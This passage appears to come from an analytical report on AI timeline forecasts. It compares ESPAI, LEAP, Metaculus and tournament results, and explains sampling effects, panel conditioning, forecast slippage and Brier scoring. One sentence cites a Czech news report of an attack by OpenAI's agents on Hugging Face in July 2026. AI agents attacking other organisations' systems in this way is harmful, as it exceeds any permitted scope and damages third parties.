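Surveys of professional economic forecasters have the same problem, because members change jobs, join late or skip a quarter. The average inflation forecast can fall simply because the member with the highest forecast didn't respond. LEAP's organisers can publish the change among respondents who answered both waves beside the overall average, but for ESPAI the evidence that opinions changed has to be indirect.

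### The fall in ESPAI's dates

| Fieldwork | Venues | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | Years away | 50% chance of full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 May–28 June 2016 | 2 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 |
| 12 June–3 August 2022 | 2 | 738 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
| 5–24 October 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 6 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

The forecasts for the first three waves come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and those for the last wave come from Portfolio. The 2016 fieldwork dates come from a follow-up study, *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022). Portfolio still gives the uncorrected 2059 for the 2022 wave. Using that figure changes two of the differences between consecutive waves by a year each, but does not change the total fall.

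Nearly all of the 19-year fall in the HLMI date came after the summer of 2022. In the six years before that, the HLMI date moved one year earlier while the date for full automation moved 28 years later, which makes it hard to tell whether researchers had become more or less confident of fast progress. The changes between 2022 and 2023 were much more consistent, with HLMI moving 13 years earlier, full automation moving 48 years earlier, and 21 of the 32 narrower tasks that appeared in both waves also moving earlier.

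Between those two waves, AI Impacts went from two publication venues to six, so the new respondents could have caused the fall. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that respondents from the four new venues and the two old ones held similar opinions. This comparison is the most useful check available because it comes close to estimating what the 2023 date would have been with the old invitation list.

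Chance is also unlikely to explain the fall. AI Impacts compared the 2022 and 2023 answers about HLMI from respondents who were asked for years, using Yuen's test, which compares means after removing the most extreme answers at both ends. If researchers' typical view had stayed the same, a difference as large as this would turn up in about one in 10,000 pairs of samples. The form of the question can't explain the fall either, because even respondents asked for probabilities, who usually give later dates, put HLMI 34 years away in 2023, while both groups combined had put it 37 years away in 2022.

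The make-up of the sample would have had to change greatly to explain a fall of 13 years. Zhang and colleagues found that researchers with first degrees from Asia expected human-level machine intelligence in about half the time that those with first degrees from North America did. If the first group expects it in 20 years and everyone else in 40, a rise of ten percentage points in the first group's share of the sample lowers the mean by two years. By this rough calculation, a 13-year fall would need a rise of 65 points, and AI conferences did not change that much in fifteen months. Several smaller changes in the sample could together produce the fall, but only if most of them pushed towards earlier dates.

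All these checks would miss one kind of selection. ChatGPT came out between the two waves, and researchers who were impressed by it may have become more willing to answer a survey about the future of AI, while those who weren't became less willing. The response rate fell slightly between the waves, so there was no rush of enthusiasts, but the mix of respondents could still have changed. This might explain a few years of the fall in the forecasts, but it seems unlikely to explain most of it.

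The five-year change between the 2023 survey and the one at the end of 2024 is harder to judge. AI Impacts again invited authors from six venues, but Portfolio's article gives neither a significance test nor a comparison of subgroups. AI Impacts also removed 472 of the 2,052 replies because it had invited those people by mistake.

The survey's organisers say that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented too, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its list. If these researchers expect HLMI sooner than academics do, their growing absence would make the survey's forecast date later than it should be, and the true fall in that date would be larger than five years.

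Even a perfect repeated cross-section cannot show whether recent AI systems changed researchers' minds. That requires asking the same researchers twice, because the field's members change between waves. Thousands of people publish their first AI paper every year, and others retire or move to different work. If the newcomers chose the field because they expect rapid progress, the field's forecast will move to an earlier date even if no individual has changed their mind. That is still a real change in what AI researchers expect.

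### The researchers who answered in 2016 and 2019

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 352 people who had answered the first ESPAI, and 84 replied. After exclusions, they could match 49 people's HLMI forecasts to those the same people had made in 2016, using the same definition and form of question. The year in which the group's forecast reached 50% moved from 2062 to 2076.

The 49 respondents first expected HLMI in about 46 years. When surveyed again after three more years of progress, they expected it in about 57 years, a shift of about 14 years in the expected date. The change was not statistically significant. Individual forecasts differ by decades, so a sample of 49 is too small to distinguish a shift of this size from chance. The result is compatible with no change or with quite a large move towards later dates.

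The team also surveyed authors from two 2018 conferences for the first time, and the 289 who gave usable forecasts had a 50% year of 2060. Zhang and colleagues averaged the answers differently from AI Impacts, so they recalculated the 2016 result with their own method and got 2058 instead of 2061. On that comparison, researchers' expectations had barely changed in three years.

But the new respondents forecast "human-level" machine intelligence, defined as machines that together do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The people recontacted from 2016 forecast the original HLMI, which covers every task. If the new respondents had answered the original question, they might have named a year later than 2060, and the result would have looked less like stability and more like the shift among the 49. This is only a possibility, since in ESPAI's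 results the easier-sounding target doesn't always get the earlier date.

The study also shows why matching respondents matters. The 49 people who replied again had given a later date in 2016 than the 2016 group as a whole, 2062 against 2058. Comparing their new date of 2076 with the whole group's 2058 would have given a shift of 18 years, four of which would have come from who replied. People with a first degree from Asia were 14% of those who replied and 29% of those who didn't. They tend to give earlier dates, so their lower response rate may explain some of the four years.

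Forecasts for particular achievements moved quite differently. In 2016, researchers gave AI a 50% chance of writing a *New York Times* bestseller by 2059. In the 2019 survey, that date had moved up to 2034. Researchers can evidently come to expect one achievement much sooner without bringing forward their date for everything.

The 2019 study can't explain ESPAI's big fall, which began three years later. Neither AI Impacts nor Zhang and colleagues have reported how the same researchers' forecasts changed between 2022 and 2024. AI Impacts might be able to, because it writes to each researcher individually and presumes that some respondents have taken the survey before. Even 100 respondents matched across waves would be valuable, because the expected change is now large.

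### LEAP's first repeated question

The first question that the Forecasting Research Institute repeated in LEAP, about AI's impact on society by 2040, uses the Technological Richter Scale. Nate Silver, an American statistician best known for election forecasts, devised the scale:

| Level | Kind of technology | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Technology of the decade | Credit cards |
| 8 | Technology of the century | Electricity |
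| 9 | Technology of the millennium | Agriculture |
| 10 | Technology of the epoch | The rise of humans |

Each panelist divides 100% among the levels. The institute calculates the expected level by multiplying each level by its probability and adding the results. Someone who gives 30% to level 7, 50% to level 8 and 20% to level 9 has an expected level of 2.1 + 4.0 + 1.8 = 7.9.

The Forecasting Research Institute compared people who had completed both waves, including 264 experts and superforecasters:

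| Group | Wave 1, summer 2025 | Wave 8, 20 April–11 May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

A change of a fifth of a level is larger than it sounds, because each step from a decade to a century to a millennium makes a technology ten times rarer. Taken literally, level 7.86 describes a technology that comes along about once in 70 years, and level 8.06 one that comes along about once in 115. For superforecasters, the change is from about once in 30 years to once in nearly 80. No panelist reasons like this, and the conversion breaks down at level 10, so these figures only give a rough sense of the size of the steps.

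The level that respondents thought most likely also changed. The share of matched experts who thought "technology of the century" most likely rose from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most common choice changed from "technology of the decade" (38%) to "technology of the century" (43%).

Between the two waves, 74% of individuals stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, 15% raised it by more than one point and 11% lowered it by more than one point. If those percentages apply to the 264 experts and superforecasters, about 40 people raised their forecasts by that much and 29 lowered them. If increases and decreases were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur nearly a quarter of the time, so these larger changes alone are weak evidence of a trend.

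The averages are more convincing because they also include the many small changes. The institute's summary gives no margin of error for them, but readers can estimate one. If the changes follow a bell curve and 74% are smaller than one point, their standard deviation is about 0.9 points. At least 204 of the 264 people were experts, since the panel has only about 60 superforecasters. The standard error of the experts' average change is then at most 0.9/√204 ≈ 0.06, and their rise of 0.20 is more than three times that. The superforecasters' rise is also about three times its standard error. Both groups probably raised their forecasts modestly.

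This is the best evidence so far that experienced people changed their minds about AI, because the same people answered the same question about the same year. But it covers only those who kept answering for nine months, and it concerns AI's impact, not when AGI will arrive. A panelist could come to expect a larger impact without changing the year they expect AGI.

### Why a date can slip

Some people always seem to expect AGI in 20 years. In 2025 they say 2045, and in 2026 they say 2046. Their predicted date is a year later, but they haven't necessarily become more pessimistic.

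Someone who gives a median of 20 years until AGI in every wave may be consistent. Suppose they think that AGI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year if it hasn't arrived already. The chance that it doesn't arrive within 20 years is 0.966²⁰ ≈ 50%, so the median is 20 years away. If AGI still hasn't arrived a year later and the yearly chance is unchanged, the median is again 20 years away.

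The median date slips more slowly under other beliefs. Someone who spreads the probability evenly over the 50 years from 2025 to 2075 has a median of 2050. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2035, only the last 40 years remain possible, and their midpoint is 2055, so the median has slipped five years in ten. Someone who is sure that AGI will arrive in exactly 2050 has no reason to change that date before then.

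If the only news is that AGI has not yet arrived, a forecast date should therefore usually move later, by up to a year per year in these examples. ESPAI's HLMI date instead moved 19 years earlier. The time remaining fell by 27 years, from 45 to 18, which includes the more than eight years that passed between the first wave and the last. Both figures are correct, and Portfolio emphasises the second.

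The choice between comparing years remaining and comparing calendar dates matters most when the date has hardly moved. *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), an early summary of ESPAI's second wave, describes the forecast as about eight years shorter than in 2016, down from 45 years to 37. Six of those eight years had passed between the two surveys, so the forecast date moved only from 2061 to 2059. The change would seem big to a reader who expected researchers to keep saying "45 years", but almost nonexistent to one who expected them to keep saying "2061".

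For most purposes the calendar year is the better measure, because it shows whether researchers think AI is ahead of their earlier forecasts. A government that wants to know how long it has to prepare needs the number of years remaining instead.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* compares forecasts for 18 narrower tasks with those from 2016 and finds that 15 had moved later, even though the HLMI date had moved earlier. Slipping also explains this difference. In 2016, researchers expected some achievements within a few years. If the expected date passes without the achievement, the next forecast has to be later, however fast the rest of the field is moving.

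The institute avoided this problem in LEAP by asking how much would have changed by a fixed year, 2040. An expert with no new information should give nearly the same answer in both waves, or a slightly lower one in the second, because nine fewer months remain for progress. The rise of 0.20 therefore, if anything, understates how far the experts' views moved.

### What repeated questioning does to people

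*Panel conditioning* is survey researchers' term for changes in people's answers caused by having taken part before. For example, an economist who had never thought about AI in drug discovery may start to notice news about it after having to forecast it. If that economist's expectations then rise, the survey has partly caused the change it is measuring, and the expectations of economists outside the panel may not have changed.

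Asking the same people again can also hide change, because those who remember their old forecast may stick to it to look consistent. Panelists who see others' predictions may move towards the middle of the group. The gap between experts and superforecasters on the Technological Richter Scale fell from 0.36 to 0.17. The averages are consistent with both groups reacting to the same news from different starting points, but also with the superforecasters seeing the experts' first-wave answers and deciding that their own were too low.

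Practice alone is a poor explanation for the rise. Superforecasters had the most forecasting experience before they joined, so practice from the monthly surveys should have affected their forecasts least, but their forecasts changed most. The public got the same background notes and had the most to learn, but their forecasts barely changed. This comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment because the three groups differ in many other ways.

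The institute could test for conditioning fairly simply by recruiting some new experts from its original lists shortly before it repeats a question and comparing their answers with those of the veterans. If the newcomers also averaged 8.06, conditioning would hardly matter. The institute would have to check that the two groups were similar, since the veterans are people who were willing to stay.

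The institute could also ask some panelists the same question twice within a month, when little has happened. Their answers would still differ a bit, because few of them have a precise probability in mind for "technology of the millennium". That difference would show how much of the change over nine months was random variation. If a quarter of panelists changed their answers by more than a point in four weeks, the 26% who did so in nine months would be no evidence that anyone had changed their mind.

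ESPAI has less of this problem, because most of its respondents in 2023 were probably new. But AI Impacts includes links to past surveys in its invitations, so new respondents can see what earlier researchers said and use it as a starting point. If they do, this would pull new answers towards old ones and make the fall in the HLMI date look smaller.

### News during and after fieldwork

A wave takes days or weeks, and the people who answer last may know things that the first ones didn't. This affected LEAP's eighth-wave question about the longest software task AI would manage by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

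Respondents who answered "three hours" in April were predicting that the record would double in eight months. By 10 May, AI had already passed that figure, so the public's median of three hours was out of date before the wave ended. The medians for experts and superforecasters, 3.4 and 3.5 hours, were only slightly above the new record.

Organisers can check whether news during fieldwork affected the results by comparing answers given before and after it. If they differ, the earlier answers make a cleaner comparison with the next wave. Shorter fieldwork also helps. AI Impacts collected its 2023 answers in under three weeks, compared with more than seven in 2022. Zhang and colleagues' fieldwork stretched over months because a technical error left questions out of some people's surveys in autumn 2019, and the corrected version went out only in March 2020.

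Delays in publication can also mislead readers about what respondents were reacting to. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, mentions the latest ESPAI results after describing an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 and the calls for a slowdown that September. The article says the survey dates from December 2024, but a hurried reader could easily take the results as the researchers' reaction to events that happened more than a year and a half later.

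### Checking a reported shift

AI Impacts announced the results of its 2023 wave with the statement that the expected time to human-level performance had dropped by one to five decades in a year. A reader can test a claim like that with a few questions:

1. **When did people answer?** The fieldwork dates for the two waves are about fifteen months apart, with the release of ChatGPT in between. Publication dates wouldn't show this.
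2. **Is the change in calendar years or in years remaining?** Here the two differ by only a year. Over the six years from 2016 to 2022 they differed by six.
3. **Did the same people answer both times?** If so, use the change among matched respondents. If not, look for a group that the organisers invited in both waves, such as authors from ESPAI's two original conferences.
4. **Did the wording, the mix of question forms or the averaging method change?** The change in averaging method alone moved the 2016 date by three years when Zhang and colleagues recalculated it.
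5. **Did related answers move the same way?** HLMI, full automation and most of the narrower tasks all came closer between 2022 and 2023, which makes a fluke in one question less likely. The "five decades" is the change for full automation alone, and the date for HLMI moved by little more than one.
6. **Is the change bigger than its own margin of error?** Two separate samples each contribute error to the difference between them. If each wave's date could be wrong by three years either way through chance, the margin for the change is √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 years. A five-year fall would just exceed it. With margins of four years each, it would not.

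Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) fell by 13 years, a change that does well on all six tests. The five-year fall that followed passes the fifth test, because the date for full automation came 18 years closer in the same period. Portfolio's article doesn't give the margins needed to tell whether it passes the sixth.

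## Why different groups and surveys disagree

Within one survey wave, everyone answers the same question at about the same time, so a gap between groups comes from differences between the people in them or from chance. A gap between two surveys can also come from differences in definitions, fieldwork dates or averaging methods, and often from several of these at once.

### Experts and the public in LEAP

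In LEAP's first three waves, experts expected faster progress than the public on most questions. Murphy and colleagues report these medians (means in the last row):

| Forecast | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Share of US work hours in which people use generative AI, 2030 | 18% | 10% |
| Best AI score on the FrontierMath problems by 2030 | 75% | 50% |
| Share of US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars, 2030 | 20% | 12% |
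| Share of sales of newly approved drugs that comes from AI-discovered drugs, 2040 | 25% | 15% |
| Chance that AI will be at least a "technology of the millennium" by 2040 | 32% | 22% |

On some questions, however, the public expected more than the experts did. For 2027, the public expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 2.5% of those sales, while experts expected 1.6%. The public expected slower growth after that, with its median rising about sixfold by 2040 and the experts' about sixteenfold. The public also expected slightly more of the panel to choose the rapid-progress scenario in 2030 (26% against 23%), although many people may have misread that question.

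Murphy and colleagues summarise the gap by imagining one expert and one member of the public picked at random. They report that the expert is "16% more likely" to give the faster forecast than chance alone would suggest. The 16% appears to be a statistic called *Cliff's delta*, which is based on pairing every expert with every member of the public. It is the share of pairs in which the expert gives the faster forecast minus the share in which the member of the public does.

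If three experts answer 10, 20 and 30% and three members of the public answer 5, 15 and 25%, they form nine expert-public pairs. The expert's answer is higher in six and lower in three. Cliff's delta is the difference between those shares, 6/9 − 3/9 = 0.33. A delta of 0.16 means that, if there are no ties, the expert gives the faster forecast in 58% of pairs and the member of the public does in 42%.

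Experts' and the public's forecasts overlap much more than their medians suggest. For work hours, the experts' median is nearly double the public's, but the delta is 0.29, and when each expert is paired with each member of the public, the member of the public gives the higher forecast in roughly a third of pairs. The researchers weighted the medians but not the deltas, so the deltas describe the people who answered, not the populations they were drawn from.

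### Professions and superforecasters

LEAP's four kinds of expert gave similar forecasts. Murphy and colleagues compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists in 408 tests and found a statistically significant difference in 32. Chance alone would produce about 20. The excess is weak evidence of real differences, because the same people answered many of the questions, so the tests aren't independent. The researchers conclude that the results cast doubt on the popular idea that economists are sceptical about AI and AI companies' staff are optimistic.

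They also acknowledge that the groups are small. With 70 people in each of two groups, the standard error of Cliff's delta is about √(141 / (3 × 70 × 70)) ≈ 0.10, so only a delta of roughly 0.19 or more would be significant. More often than not, the comparison would miss a gap between economists and industry staff as large as the overall gap between experts and the public. The finding therefore rules out a large divide between the professions, but not a moderate one.

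Superforecasters were statistically indistinguishable from experts on 69% of the forecasts, expected less progress on 26% and expected more on 4%. The median superforecaster expected driverless cars to provide 8% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, compared with the experts' 20%. But superforecasters weren't consistently more cautious. They expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 45% of sales in 2040, compared with the experts' 25%, and in the eighth wave they gave slightly earlier dates than experts for both AGI and eight-hour software tasks.

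Experts disagree with one another far more than the average expert disagrees with the average member of the public. For example, a quarter of experts thought AI-discovered drugs would bring in most of the sales they were asked about by 2040, while another quarter thought these drugs would bring in less than 10%.

Experts with high forecasts for driverless cars pointed out that the operator Waymo was more than doubling in size every year. They argued that a bigger fleet collects more data, which makes the cars safer and allows further expansion. Experts with low forecasts replied that companies had overpromised before and that each region needs its own adjustments, down to individual junctions. The two groups mainly disagreed about whether success in Phoenix makes success in New York much easier.

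Forecasts of general AI progress reflect a similar disagreement. Experts who forecast rapid progress expected recent trends to continue and AI to speed up AI research. Those who forecast slow progress cited shortages of energy and good training data, or thought that even moderate progress would need a fundamentally different kind of AI. Economists and engineers can be on either side, which helps explain why the two groups' median forecasts are close.

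### Expecting progress and welcoming it

Faster forecasts don't always go with more favourable attitudes. In LEAP's eighth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what AI would do to the US and its people over the next 20 years:

| Answer | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's overall effect on the US will be positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| People will become better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
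| People will become worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

Superforecasters were the most positive about AI's overall effect, although in the first three waves they had generally expected a little less progress than experts did. The public was gloomier than experts about some things, but the two groups were equally worried about relationships.

In Pew Research Center's one-time comparison of AI experts with US adults, published in 2025, 56% of the experts and 17% of the adults expected AI's effect on the US over the next 20 years to be positive. That 39-point gap is much wider than the 15.5-point gap in LEAP. The expert figures in the two studies are almost the same, so nearly all of the difference between the gaps comes from the public samples.

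Pew samples the public at random, while LEAP's public group consists mostly of practised survey-takers. Pew's 17% is therefore the better guide to what Americans in general thought at the time of its survey. LEAP's 42% may be closer to what they would say after spending more time on the subject. The surveys also took place at different times, and if only one offered a neutral option, fewer of its respondents would have chosen "positive".

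### Four surveys side by side

Dates for human-level AI usually differ more between surveys than between groups in the same survey. Two more sources widen the range of dates.

One is a poll of attendees at the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and in work on other threats to humanity's survival. The organisers ran the poll in February 2026, and 59 attendees agreed to make their answers public. The other is Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from its users. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports its forecast from the same month.

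| Group | Target, in brief | Fieldwork | 50% date | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | AGI: beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 20 April–11 May 2026 | 2050 | Median answer, assuming most panelists agree before 2100 that AGI exists |
| ESPAI authors | HLMI: every task, better and more cheaply | December 2024 | 2042 | Year in which the pooled distribution reaches 50% |
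| ESPAI authors | Full automation: every occupation | December 2024 | 2098 | Same |
| AI safety leaders | AGI: could automate over 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy | February 2026 | 2033 | Median answer |
| Metaculus forecasters | AGI: a four-part test that includes robotics | February 2026 | 2033 | Combined forecast |

The safety leaders' definition is close to ESPAI's full automation of labour. Both require machines to be able to do a job better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone uses them for it. The main difference is that the safety leaders' definition can leave out almost a tenth of roles. That exception could matter a great deal, since the last few occupations may take decades longer than the rest, but it is unlikely to explain all of the 65 years between 2033 and 2098.

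Whether a definition includes physical work explains little of the gap between the dates given by safety leaders and LEAP's experts. Several safety leaders said that including manual jobs had made their dates later, and one put the effect at one to three years. LEAP's definition leaves out physical work, yet its experts gave a date 17 years later than the safety leaders. Other parts of LEAP's definition are stricter, such as the requirement to succeed in every non-physical occupation, so the definitions could still account for some of the gap.

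Differences in fieldwork dates probably don't explain LEAP's late result either. LEAP's fieldwork was the most recent of the four, and ESPAI's forecasts had been moving earlier in the years before it. If AI Impacts had surveyed its authors in spring 2026, they might well have given a date before 2042, which would have widened the gap. Forecasts don't always move earlier, though. According to 80,000 Hours, the Metaculus date moved later by two years over the year to February 2026.

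Correcting for the statistic widens the disagreement. Without the assumption that most of the panel will agree before 2100, LEAP's date is about 2057 or 2058, roughly 25 years later than the safety leaders' date.

The groups themselves also differ. The 59 safety leaders agree unusually closely on dates. Half of their dates fall between 2031 and 2036, and the latest, 2045, is still earlier than the date given by LEAP's median expert, though for a different definition. The safety leaders also gave a median 25% chance that humanity will become extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. The median ESPAI respondent gave 10% for a similar outcome caused by AI alone, with no time limit.

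No group in the table answered another group's question, so nobody can say how many years of the difference come from the definitions and how many from the choice of people. The two factors may also interact. For example, leaving the hardest tenth of jobs out of the definition might move a sceptic's date by fifty years and a safety leader's by two.

Three groups have forecast AGI on the Metaculus definition, which removes one of the differences:

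- In 2022, 33 superforecasters gave a median 25% chance by about 2048.
- In 2023, Samotsvety, a team of very successful forecasters who had studied AI closely, gave about 28% by 2030.
- In February 2026, Metaculus users gave 25% by 2029.

The first two forecasts are nearly two decades apart, although all the forecasters had strong records. Samotsvety's members knew more about AI, but they answered after the release of ChatGPT and had given later dates the year before. Even with the same definition, the effect of who answered can't be separated from the effect of when they answered.

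*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* concludes that definitions explain only some of the disagreement. People with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. LEAP's results support this, since its experts all receive the same definitions and background figures but still disagree widely.

### Asking two samples the same questions

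A better test is to ask identical questions of separately recruited samples of the same kinds of people. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the public about the US economy for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). LEAP's panelists answered a shorter version from 9 February to 2 March 2026.

The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 (3%) completed the survey. They kept the 121 who met their criteria: 69 economists, 27 people from the AI industry and 25 AI policy researchers. They also surveyed 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour for up to ten hours.

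Participants gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, using scenarios much like LEAP's. They then forecast economic growth, employment and inequality for 2030 and 2050, first overall and then for each scenario. Their answers can therefore be used to separate disagreement about how fast AI will progress from disagreement about the economic effects of a given rate of progress.

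Suppose Alice gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects annual growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. Her overall forecast is 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4%. Bob gives rapid progress a 10% chance and expects growth of 6% if it happens and 2.4% if it doesn't, so his forecast is about 2.8%. If Alice adopted Bob's 10%, her forecast would fall to 2.6%, so the gap between their forecasts comes almost entirely from their disagreement about how likely rapid progress is.

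Karger and colleagues found the opposite among their experts, who disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. For the labour force participation rate in 2050 (the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one), the difference between rapid and slower AI progress accounted for only 4% of the variance in forecasts. Disagreement between experts assuming the same scenario accounted for 52%, and each expert's own uncertainty within a scenario accounted for most of the rest.

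The scenarios describe AI only up to 2030, so two experts who both assume rapid progress may still picture very different AI in 2050. The calculation behind that result counts this difference as disagreement about the economy. It also combines the slow and moderate scenarios, which hides any disagreement about which is more likely.

The table gives the median in the original study first and the median in LEAP second:

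| Group | GDP growth in 2030 | GDP growth in 2030 if progress is rapid | Chance of rapid progress by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% / 2.5% | 3.3% / 3.0% | 10% / 20% |
| AI specialists | 2.5% / 2.5% | 3.7% / 4.0% | 15% / 23% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% / 2.5% | 3.7% / 3.5% | 10% / 15% |
| Public | 2.4% / 2.5% | 3.5% / 3.8% | 19% / 20% |

The economic forecasts were similar across all groups. This is good evidence that a median can stay about the same when the sample changes, if the question uses a familiar measure with a long historical record. The agreement may also reflect a shared starting point, because participants saw past figures, and about 2.5% is an easy answer for anyone who has just read that growth was 2.4% in 2025.

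The forecasts of AI progress didn't match as well. LEAP's economists gave rapid progress twice the chance that the other economists did. LEAP's smaller share of economists can't explain this gap, because the comparison is among economists only. LEAP's fieldwork was later, so recent advances may have influenced its panelists more. They had also been forecasting AI for months, and may take it more seriously than most of their profession. Differences in sample and timing were enough to double the estimate, so it is unsurprising that surveys that also use different definitions disagree.

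The LEAP wave also showed a difference between professions that earlier waves had not. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median computer scientist expected economic growth of 5% in 2030, while the median economist expected 3%. The two professions may agree about how fast AI will improve but disagree about how quickly the economy will respond, a subject on which economists have more relevant training.

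### Knowledge, self-selection and interest

Experts may expect faster AI progress than the public because they know more about AI. They may also have chosen the field because they already believed in it, or their money and reputations may depend on its success.

Superforecasters are useful for comparing these explanations because their record comes from geopolitical forecasting, not from work on AI. Nearly all of those invited to LEAP took part, so enthusiasm for AI can't have much influenced who joined. In the first three waves, their forecasts were much closer to the experts' than to the public's, which suggests that career choice and financial interest are not the main cause of experts' forecasts of fast progress. Superforecasters did expect slightly less progress than experts overall, so self-selection or financial interest may have a modest effect.

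This supports knowledge as an explanation for the disagreement, though perhaps not professional knowledge. Superforecasters typically spent about twice as long on each survey as experts and three times as long as the public, so careful reading may matter more than a career in AI. The better-informed forecasts could still be wrong, and only comparing them with outcomes can show whether they are.

Self-selection is a more convincing explanation for some of the gaps between surveys. Someone who expects AGI in 2080 has little reason to devote a career to its dangers now, so a meeting of AI safety leaders will include few such people. 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus also attracts people unusually interested in AI. These two groups gave the earliest dates in the cross-survey table. But people who follow AI closely also know more about it, so their knowledge could also explain the early dates.

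Financial bias is easiest to suspect in the heads of AI companies, who in early 2025 were predicting AGI within two to five years. 80,000 Hours points out that they want to promote their work and raise money, but also that they see the next systems before anyone else. The industry staff on LEAP's panel, who can win prizes for accuracy, didn't forecast systematically faster progress than its economists or policy specialists. This is evidence against a general industry bias, but too few of them worked at the five leading companies, which have the most at stake, to tell us much about bias there.

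Self-interest can't easily explain why superforecasters were the most positive about AI's effect on the country. It may better explain the public's worries, since people can agree about what will happen and still differ about who will be harmed. In the study by Karger and colleagues, the public's median forecasts for growth and employment in 2030 were close to the economists'. But only 13.7% of the economists supported a government job guarantee and 37.4% supported a universal basic income, while the public supported both.

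## Whether the forecasts have come true

Most of the headline dates in these surveys are decades away. But experts and superforecasters have also predicted test scores, company revenue and specific achievements one to ten years ahead, and enough time has passed to check some of those forecasts.

### How to score a probability

A forecast that gives an event a 60% chance can't be marked simply right or wrong, so researchers usually score such forecasts with the *Brier score*, the square of the gap between the probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better.

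| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81 | 0.1² = 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 | 0.6² = 0.36 |

Squared-error scoring penalizes a confident mistake far more than a hesitant one. It also gives forecasters their best expected score only when they report the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 30% chance. If they say 30%, their expected score is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21, where lower is better. If they say 50% it is 0.25, and if they say 0% it is 0.30.

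A score on one question is poor evidence of skill, because events with a 10% chance should still happen one time in ten. Analysts therefore average scores over many questions. When panelists give quantiles instead of probabilities, about half of all outcomes should fall between a good forecaster's 25% and 75% quantiles.

LEAP's prizes for accuracy give panelists a financial reason to study the details that decide how each question resolves. Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* interviews Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP. One question asked for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. These are seven famous problems in mathematics, only one of which had an accepted solution at the time. Mayland found that the Clay Mathematics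 Institute, which awards the prizes, accepts a solution only after it has been published for at least two years. To count by the end of 2027, a solution therefore had to be published by the end of 2025. He gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040, and said that details like this would help his Brier score.

Prizes do less to encourage accuracy in the 2040 forecast, because nobody will collect one for many years. They can also distort forecasts if only the top scorer wins, since forecasters then have a reason to exaggerate and hope to be lucky.

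### The 2022 tournament

In June 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages over four months, with rewards for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Participants could change their answers until 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

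The tournament had 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (September 2025) scores the 38 whose outcomes were known by mid-2025. Four of the AI questions concerned MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects), QuALITY (questions about long texts) and the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

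| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The olympiad forecasts of 2.3% and 8.6% have Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, close to the worst possible score of 1. Gizmodo notes that the experts had expected AI to win gold in 2030.

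These were bad misses, but all four outcomes depended on language models improving quickly, so anyone who underestimated that improvement was likely to get all of them wrong.

Forecasts of climate technology, by contrast, were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

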